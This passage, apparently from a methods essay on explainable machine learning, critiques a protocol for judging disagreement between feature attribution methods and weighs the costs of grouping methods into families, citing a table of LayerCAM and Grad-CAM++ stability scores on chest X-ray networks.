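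2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget.
4. Call the disagreement substantive only if the methods match on all of these.

This order is sensible because the early checks take little effort and explain many disagreements. However, the protocol omits the path, which Sarpong and Commey include in their Principle 1. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value could match on the first three steps and still give different scores for $x_1^2x_2$ because they follow different paths. Under the protocol, that would count as a substantive disagreement, although under Principle 1 it would be a result of the choice of method.

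The protocol also applies only when methods disagree, so an analyst who gets the same ranking from gradient × input and LRP-0 has no reason to use it, even though this agreement needs checking too.

### What the procedure costs

The extra computation is modest. Four of the eight methods in the planned study use random numbers, so measuring self-agreement adds four runs. The weak copies add two more, and leaving out families only requires recalculating the ranks. The larger budgets for the convergence tests can require a lot of computation, but the team needs them only on the pilot data.

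A more serious drawback is that the study has fewer entries. Eight methods become four families, which is too few to estimate how the results would vary with a different choice of families. Grouping the methods loses little independent evidence, because related methods added little, but it makes the study look less comprehensive.

Critics may also dispute how the methods are grouped into families. In the planned study, DeepLIFT barely passed the cutoff of 0.95. If it were treated as a separate family, integrated gradients would have a rank of 2.18 and KernelSHAP 2.23, reversing their order. This reversal is another sign that the two methods are tied. Fixing the families in advance prevents researchers from choosing a grouping to get the ranking they want, but it doesn't make the grouping correct. They should therefore also report the ranking under any other grouping that a reasonable critic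 might prefer.

Merging related methods can also hide real differences between them. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) studied three networks that classify chest X-rays. They used two class-activation methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, and measured how much the highlighted regions overlapped before and after fine-tuning.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ | Family average |
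| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InceptionV3 | **0.777** | 0.643 | **0.710** |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | **0.690** | 0.695 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.451 |

Elangovan and Ting found that InceptionV3 looks the most stable under LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 does under Grad-CAM++. Averaging the two methods would put InceptionV3 slightly ahead and hide this disagreement. They argue that claims about stability need several attribution methods, but both of theirs come from the same family, which weights a network's internal feature maps by gradients. Their results are good evidence that a single class-activation method isn't enough, but they don't show which network would look more stable under a method from another family.

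A study can publish every method's scores and group methods into families only when computing averages and rankings. Readers choosing between LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ can then look up the individual results.
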